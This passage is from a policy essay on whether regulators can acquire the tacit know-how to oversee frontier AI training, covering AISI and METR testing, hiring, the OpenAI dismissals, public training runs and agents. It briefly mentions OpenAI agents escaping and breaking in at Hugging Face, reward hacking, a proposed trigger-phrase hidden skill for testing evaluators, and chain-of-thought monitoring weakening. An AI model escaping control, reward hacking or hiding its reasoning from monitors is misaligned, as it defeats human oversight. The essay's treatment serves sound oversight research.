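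OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, with the safeguards against hacking switched off, and AISI tested it over four days. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the public versions would behave differently. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and nobody was defending the network, so a real company might be harder to break into.

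AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in the company's safety policy. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when told only the goal. Zero Energy is a single simulated network and is mainly relevant to the second criterion.

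Here an outside body and the developer reached the same view, but that does not prove that their elicitation is equally good. Both Astra models scored 100%, so no tester could have got a higher success rate from them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero, and a more skilled tester might have got it to succeed. However, the same testers succeeded every time with the newer models, which makes it less likely that their methods caused Sol's failure.

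METR's measurements are the other main success. In May 2026 METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. By November it had added harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours.

Other outsiders can check this work because METR publishes its data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The rate at which the task length doubles changed by less than 10% in every variation. The lengths themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's estimates are therefore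 a better guide to how fast models are improving than to exactly what any one model can do.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with OpenAI's and Google's data on the length of real tasks that models complete for company staff 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is weak evidence against METR's measurements, because the estimates are extrapolated from a general capability index, and METR says that its tasks are cleaner than real work, which involves other people and has goals that a program can't check. Testers who lacked the skill to draw out a model's abilities would also have produced lower figures than the companies.

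METR has also begun to test messier work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Designing a good test is apparently still a skill that people, including METR's staff, have and models lack.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and AISI relied on specialists in network security. Their record is good evidence that people outside the companies can test models well, but weaker evidence that officials without such backgrounds could.

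### Skill, access, money or time

The clearest limit in METR's recent work at Anthropic was how much evidence METR could publish. Anthropic let METR look closely at how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. METR's staff were therefore well informed, but other people have to trust their conclusions without seeing most of that evidence.

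METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. If the engineers' tacit knowledge were what an overseer needed, Anthropic's researchers should have been much surer than METR's.

Outsiders are also short of time. AISI took five months to build a test that the first new models beat. At METR's rate of a doubling every 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete grows about 2.6-fold in five months. A test designed to be hard for today's models may therefore be easy for new ones by the time it is ready. More staff would help, and the companies could also help by giving earlier warning of what new models will be able to do.

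The European Union has written some of this into its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risk, signatories promise state-of-the-art elicitation, which includes training the model further and adjusting its scaffold, tools and token budget. Their elicitation must at least match what likely misusers could achieve. The code also asks them to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Whether a company has done enough is partly a matter of judgement, because the state of the art changes every few months.

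Outsiders can already criticise companies' written promises about elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 75% for its commitment to match attackers' efforts to elicit a model's capabilities. The company listed fine-tuning, several agents working together and optimised prompts among its methods. The graders wanted to know what resources it assumed attackers would have and how much computation it would use for fine-tuning. A person with interactional expertise could ask both questions.

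A paired test would show whether anything tacit remains. The company's team and an outside team would test the same version of a model on the same unfamiliar tasks, without seeing each other's results. Each would begin with its usual methods and budget. The outsiders would then repeat the work with the company's token budget, then with its level of access, and finally with its scaffold and notes. If the gap between the teams' results closed when the outsiders got more tokens, the limit had been money. If it closed only when they got the scaffold and notes, the missing knowledge had been secret or unwritten, and a rule could require the company to hand it over. Any gap remaining at the end would be the best evidence yet that elicitation depends on something people cannot write down.

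The test would need many tasks, because in a set of 50 the 6-point difference Starace found for GPT-5.5 would be three tasks, which chance could easily produce. It would also need a model whose true ability the organisers knew, because two teams who agree may both have missed something. The organisers could train a model to have a particular skill and show it only after a secret phrase, then see which team found the skill without the phrase. Adding a third team of competent engineers who had never tested a model, and who worked only from METR's written procedure, would show how much of the testers' skill can be conveyed in writing. The company would have to agree to all this, or a regulator would have to order it.

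## How outsiders could gain the know-how: people, public training runs and AI agents

The fourth premise in the argument about know-how is that outsiders cannot acquire it without running frontier training themselves. AI companies do not act as if this were true. When they lack a skill, they usually hire somebody who has it, which is much quicker than repeating the work that produced it. A government could do the same, or learn by training a smaller model in public. It might also get help from AI agents, which now do part of the training work.

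### People who have done the work

Researchers change employers so often that frontier AI now resembles "a single, tightly connected ecosystem", according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Noam Shazeer and the Nobel laureate John Jumper both left Google, Shazeer for OpenAI and Jumper for Anthropic. Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines Lab within a year, and has reportedly rejoined OpenAI.

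Some of what these people know is secret, but they also have knowledge that no document contains. A document covers the questions its author expected, whereas a former engineer can look at the log of a run she had nothing to do with and notice that something is missing. A long run without any rollbacks would make her suspicious, for example, because all the K2 runs needed at least one. Her new colleagues can also copy habits whose importance she has never noticed, which is how the laser builders passed on some of their skill.

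Hiring one person may not be enough if a group holds the knowledge. Fortune (2026) reported in January that OpenAI had hired Barret Zoph and two others from the founding team of Thinking Machines, and that the two would report to Zoph. People who arrive together can keep working as they did before. A regulator that hires one engineer gets her memory of how her old team worked, which will quickly become outdated, as Collins's knowledge of physics did. The regulator would do better to hire several people from different companies and replace some of them every year or two.

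Independent testers already have people with relevant experience, including METR's founder, who came from OpenAI. But people also leave for AI companies. Jasmine Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute before joining OpenAI in 2025, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an independent testing group, before he also joined OpenAI.

Dean Ball doubts that a central government regulator could keep up. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. Developers who opted in would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. Private bodies could presumably pay engineers more than a civil service can. They would also have a reason to be lenient with developers, who could choose a rival certifier, and Ball includes safeguards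 against such a race to the bottom.

### What it costs to hire them

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. According to Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. They also cite a model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to leave universities for industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. A regulator would most like to hire these early-career researchers, since they are skilled and recently trained.

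Some researchers will accept lower pay in return for other things they value, such as the freedom to publish. Schneier and Sanders cite evidence that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than similar jobs that forbid it. That discount is small compared with the gap between a government salary and Meta's offer, and it is of little use to a regulator, which has to keep what it learns confidential. Independent evaluators and universities can let their staff publish, so they may find it easier to recruit than the regulator.

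Universities are losing people too. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Kevin Frazier, the law professor who warned of a "tokenocracy", and Bharat Chandar of Stanford describe colleagues leaving for the AI companies. They call the resulting concentration of expertise the "Silicon Tower" and point out that its members use models months ahead of those the public can get. These departures leave regulators with fewer independent experts to consult today, and fewer people to teach the experts they will need in ten years.

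In a secondment, an organisation lends a member of staff to another for a fixed time. Von Knebel describes schemes in several countries. British government departments bring in specialists from finance, Singapore also sends its civil servants to work in private companies, and Canada aims to place 50 outside leaders in its public service. For learning how to train AI models, sending officials out is probably more useful than bringing engineers in, because an official who has spent a year beside engineers returns with some of their know-how, while an engineer on loan takes hers with her when she leaves. Von Knebel warns that borrowing expertise without building any can make a regulator more dependent.

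He also reports mixed evidence on whether officials who might later work in industry favour it. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which would reward officials for doing their job well. Other evidence indicates that commissioners who went on to industry jobs became more supportive of industry during their last year in office. Both findings could be true if officials benefit from a reputation for toughness early on and from doing favours at the end. In that case, a regulatory agency could get much of the benefit of a cooling-off period, which bars officials from industry jobs for a time, by taking departing staff off any case that involves a likely employer. This would deter fewer recruits than a long ban.

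Confidentiality is harder to protect. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly using Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. In general, the law lets people take their skills to a new job but not their old employer's secrets, and the two are hard to separate in practice. An engineer who knows that a certain data mixture fails may see that knowledge as experience, not a secret. A company might therefore have good reason to object to an inspector who came from a competitor or might soon go to one.

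### The OpenAI dismissals

Outsiders can also learn from people who stay at the labs, as long as those people are free to talk. That freedom came into dispute in October 2026, when it became public that OpenAI had dismissed Wang, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Tomek Korbak. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact while it reviewed the escape of OpenAI's agents and their break-in at Hugging Face. Balesni had worked on the same investigation.

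OpenAI said an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

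Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They say OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they stood at the time. Balesni was working with people at other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.

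Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers are defending themselves. Employers often have legal reasons to say little about why they dismissed someone.

The episode matters for tacit knowledge even if OpenAI's account is correct. METR could ask for files, but somebody had to tell it which ones were worth reading and which odd-looking entries were routine. Korbak and colleagues say that close communication with the reviewers was essential to building trust, and they call for "high-bandwidth" channels between company researchers and outside safety organisations. An employee who isn't sure what she may say will probably answer every question truthfully but volunteer nothing, as some of the laser laboratories did, and the reviewers would then miss the details they did not know to ask about.

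OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in limiting informal talk, which can leak trade secrets or security weaknesses, and nobody can check afterwards what people said. Informal talk can also mislead, because reviewers who rely on one friendly contact may come to see the incident as that person does.

Clear rules about what employees may tell outside reviewers would help both sides. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state how its employees may work with outside safety organisations. A company could name the people who may talk to reviewers and the subjects they must avoid, and promise not to punish anyone who keeps to those limits in good faith. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Employees learn a great deal from their colleagues, so this access will be much less useful if OpenAI's staff are afraid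 to talk to the evaluators.

### Training a model in public

An official could instead learn by helping to train a model at a public institution. The K2 Team worked at a university. In Switzerland, two federal institutes of technology and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, an open model whose data and development process are also public. Its makers wanted a trustworthy model for industry and public administration that respects data licences and works in local languages. Schneier and Sanders note that the makers did not set out to compete with the frontier companies, and present Apertus as an example for other countries.

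An official who spent a year with such a team would see dozens of spikes and rollbacks, and hear the engineers argue about what to do. She would gain most of the ostensive knowledge that she could not get from a brief visit to a company. She might also see training go wrong in ways that matter for safety. For example, the K2 Team audited its models for reward hacking, which means satisfying the checking program without doing the task. An inspector would struggle to judge reward hacking from a company's log.

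A public project has other advantages over a secondment to a company. The official would not become loyal to a developer she might later oversee. Nearly everything she learned would be public, so she could teach it to her colleagues and publish it. The chance to publish might also attract people who would turn down an ordinary government post.

These runs are much smaller than those at the frontier, and even the K2 flagship's pretraining fell well below the European threshold. The results are closer than the difference in size suggests. *K2-Horizon* reports that the flagship beat one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra, on a test of using software tools and came close to another, Luna. It beat both on a banking test, and its main weakness was expert-level science. A public team can evidently practise fairly recent methods without frontier computing power.

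Some lessons from small runs would mislead a trainee, though. The K2 Team says that post-training is where its recipes differ most between model sizes. Long training on many-step tasks made its small models prone to repeating themselves in loops, so the team added a short corrective stage that the flagship did not need. Someone who had trained only small models would learn to watch for looping but would have no experience with problems that appear only on very large clusters. She would also not see how a company behaves when a safety problem threatens a product launch.

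The K2 Team gives no cost, so this is a rough estimate. The flagship's pretraining took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip running at 40% of its peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 700,000 hours to perform them, which comes to about $2 million at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. The full cost must have been several times larger, because the team also paid for staff, experiments, discarded branches, later training and the generation of about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Even if the total were $20 million, a national government could afford it every year, though most universities could not. A new frontier model costs billions.

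Supervisors would have to train a model every year, or nearly, because the experience goes out of date quickly. The K2 Team's advice on when to expect spikes was out of date within a year. A supervisor who trained a model in 2024 would have learned little about reinforcement learning on long tasks, which has since become one of the most important parts of the work. But she would still recognise a healthy loss curve and know how often experienced engineers guess wrong.

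Nobody seems to have tested whether this kind of experience makes people better overseers. A government could test it cheaply by giving the records of a flawed run, such as SmolLM3's first attempt, to officials who had worked on a public project and to others who had only read about training, and seeing which group found the fault.

### Agents that do the training

AI agents are also starting to do the work that gives engineers their know-how. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that in September 2026, OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from agents for every day they worked themselves. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) noted that the company's chief scientist published a call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at the same time.

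In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October the agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The estimates were 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Also in November, METR found that public models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

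Monitoring a run is one of the hardest tasks for an inspector, so the 79% figure is encouraging for outsiders. If agents that anyone can rent have this skill, an inspector with a company's logs could have an agent compare them with the logs of the 58 runs the K2 Team has released and list anything unusual. She would still have to decide whether an unusual event mattered, but she would know which events to ask the engineers about.

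Agents might also turn unwritten skill into written advice. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tried this with mathematics tutors. The study used 700 conversations in which a young pupil makes a mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and another from an expert. OpenAI's GPT-4o read examples and wrote down the steps that the experts seemed to follow. The researchers then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics. One group got these steps, another got three steps that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with expert tutors, and a third got no guidance.

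People given GPT-4o's steps wrote better replies than people given the experts' own steps, and came closer to the experts' scores. The experts had shown more in their replies than they could explain in an interview. But GPT-4o also scored the replies, so it may have favoured those that followed its own advice, though the researchers checked its scores against those of experienced tutors. The task, correcting a child's arithmetic, is also far simpler than rescuing a training run.

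The method suits training records, which show what the engineers did but seldom why. A model that read hundreds of decisions about how far to roll back a run, along with their results, might work out a rule that the engineers could not state. But only the leading companies have these records for their own runs.

### Whether a model can hold a group's tacit knowledge

Harry Collins is sceptical about how much know-how models can acquire. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), he and the computer scientist Simon Thorne argue that models lack the collective tacit knowledge of expert groups. New scientific knowledge begins in conversation within small, closed groups, and only some of it is later written down. Models learn from writing and have no access to those conversations, so they are weakest on the newest knowledge.

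Collins and Thorne give the example of a paper that Collins sent to several gravitational-wave physicists. It attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them admitted that it was professionally done, but the physicists chose not to study it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and something about the style put them off. Someone could try to turn these reasons into rules, such as a limit on how often a paper may cite its own author, but Collins and Thorne doubt that anyone could say where the limit should be.

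The other example comes from the laser, whose circuit included a capacitor about the size of a car battery. Someone working from a diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, but then the wire to the upper electrode was too long and the laser did not work. Groups that had learned from a working laser hung the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, which kept the wire short. They could do this without knowing why it mattered, and the explanation was widely written down only later. Collins and Thorne think every advancing science keeps producing knowledge of this kind, so some of it is always missing from the written record.

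They admit that their argument may not hold in future, and there is already evidence against parts of it. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge work in seven fields, including software, mathematics and academic research. They collected 2.8 million texts and the verdicts on them, such as whether a conference had accepted a paper. They trained one set of models to predict the verdicts from written criteria and automatic checks, and gave another set the texts as well.

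The models that saw the texts predicted better in every field. Written criteria captured at least 85% of what could be predicted in software, mathematics, law and journalism, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Peer review is probably the closest of these to deciding which research idea deserves an expensive test. The gap also tended to be wider where more people took part in the judgement, as Collins's theory of collective knowledge would suggest.

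This supports Collins's view that groups know things they cannot put into words. But the models picked up some of that knowledge from texts and verdicts alone, which counts against the view that it can be learned only through talk. Spangher and colleagues avoid calling what they measured tacit knowledge, and predicting a verdict is not the same as doing good research.

Collins and Thorne also hold that models seem to become cleverer mainly because people write down more of the answers. That doesn't fit recent mathematics, where a model has helped find an answer nobody had written down. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) mentions that someone used an Anthropic model in July 2026 to find a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing open problem. But a correct counterexample takes minutes to verify, while testing a data mixture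 for model training may take a full run.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. She asks whether something inside the model causes and explains its behaviour. A regulator who wants help with a log can ignore this dispute if the help is good.

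### Whose agents have the craft

If Collins and Thorne are right that a model's know-how depends on which conversations it can follow, AI companies have the best material. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between colleagues who know each other as part of the conversation. A developer could train its agents on its own engineers' messages, code and failed experiments, which no outsider has. Its best agents might then be far better at the craft of training than any model a regulator can rent. That would make oversight harder, because the know-how would have moved from a few people, whom a government might hire, into an unreleased model.

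Chuma and colleagues describe something similar in AI systems that prove theorems. A model suggests steps and a separate program checks the finished proof. The judgement about which steps are worth trying is in the model's weights, where nobody can read it, so people learn little from a correct proof about how to find the next one.

In one respect, know-how in a model is easier to share than know-how in a person. A company can copy a model exactly, and a regulator with enough power could order it to let inspectors use its best internal agent, but could not make an engineer pass on a skill she cannot describe. However, an inspector who checked a company with its own agent would again depend on that company. For a second opinion, the inspector might use a competitor's agent, or an open-weight model, which would be some months behind but under her control.

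Agents may also reduce what engineers know. Chuma and colleagues cite a study in which experienced doctors used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. After a few months, they found fewer growths than before when they worked without it. In another study, programmers who learned a new software library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned without it. Nobody has published a similar study of AI researchers. But if agents watch the runs, junior engineers will see fewer loss curves, and after some years there may be few people left with the experience that governments want to hire. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected weapons design skills to be lost in a similar way if nobody practised them. Insiders would then have less of an advantage over outsiders, and neither group could judge a run without a model's help.

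Handing work to agents could give supervisors a much better record of why decisions were made. An engineer who decides to ignore a jump in the loss often leaves no record of her reasons, but an agent usually works through the problem in writing before it acts. The company can store this text, known as the agent's chain of thought, and a supervisor could then read why the agent rewound training by 500 steps and not 3,500.

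This depends on the written reasoning reflecting how the agent really decided. Korbak, who worked on this problem at OpenAI, warns in a letter with Wang and Balesni that frontier models are getting harder to monitor. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as calling monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". They want companies to avoid designs that would make the reasoning harder to follow. A regulator could require developers to keep the reasoning of any agent that makes decisions about a training run, but the records would be of little use if the agents stopped reasoning in words people can read.
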